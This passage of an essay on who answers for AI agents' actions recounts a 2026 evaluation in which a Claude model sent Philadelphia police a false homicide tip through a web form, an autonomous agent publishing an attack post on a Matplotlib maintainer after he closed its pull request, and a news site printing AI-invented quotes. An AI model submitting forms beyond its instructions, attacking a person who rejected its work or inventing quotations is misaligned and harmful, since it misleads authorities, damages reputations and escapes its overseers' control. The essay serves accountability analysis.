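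Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. However, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The site marked the model's false homicide tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

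Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is fair as far as the investigation goes, since no detective acted on the tip. But a spam filter unconnected to Anthropic kept the tip from reaching the detectives.

Anthropic is clearly responsible for this. It made the model, set the task, wrote the instructions and kept the logs, so it was supplier, system owner and senior manager at once. Whoever planned the test could have known that random webpages contain forms, and could have stopped the model from submitting any. Anthropic could also have found the tip sooner, because it had the logs all along.

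The limit "nothing destructive" left the model to judge what was destructive. Telling a drafting tool to "make no inappropriate promises" would leave it with a similar judgment. A system owner can write a more specific instruction, but the only dependable limit is one that the software enforces, such as giving the tool no means of sending a letter. Anthropic did something similar afterwards when it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

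#### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular Python tool for drawing charts, as a volunteer. In February an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to the code, and Shambaugh closed the request. According to Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent behind the account, "MJ Rathbun", replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The post accused him of "gatekeeping" and said he had decided that AI agents "aren't welcome contributors", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

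In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes this as a first-of-its-kind case of misaligned AI behaviour outside a laboratory. 404 Media was more cautious and called MJ Rathbun an "alleged" AI agent, because people have sometimes pretended to be agents online.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software on its own. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine, had its own accounts and switched between several AI models. According to The Decoder, the operator apologised to Shambaugh but claimed not to have asked for the post or read it before it appeared.

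If that is true, the operator steered the post even less than an official who pastes in an email and presses run. It is still a poor excuse, because the operator gave the agent somewhere to publish and did not require anyone to approve its posts. Anyone who sets up a system so that they will not see what it publishes could have known more and changed the arrangement.

The operator was also unsure which model had added or altered some lines in the agent's instruction files, according to a passage quoted on Hacker News. The operator guessed that this happened after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. So the operator could not say exactly what instructions the agent had been following, or why. An office that lets a tool rewrite its own instructions would have the same trouble explaining a letter, unless it kept every version of those instructions.

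The two cases differ most in what the people affected could do. The Philadelphia police knew which company to criticise, and Anthropic had to explain itself publicly. Shambaugh received an apology and an account he could not easily verify, from someone he could not identify. Someone was responsible for the post, but no forum could question them or impose consequences while they stayed anonymous.

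Ars Technica, a technology news site, then published an article about the affair with quotations from Shambaugh that AI had invented. This was another failure of checking, but readers knew which publication to complain to, and it had the power to withdraw the article, which it did.

A department that lets an agent answer its mailbox would be taking over a class of letters in the sense described above, whether or not it had done the audit. The last human decision would be to let the agent send mail, so the official who made that decision should own every letter that follows, and the letters should carry that official's name. Until the audit is complete, the agent could write drafts, but the department should not let it send them.
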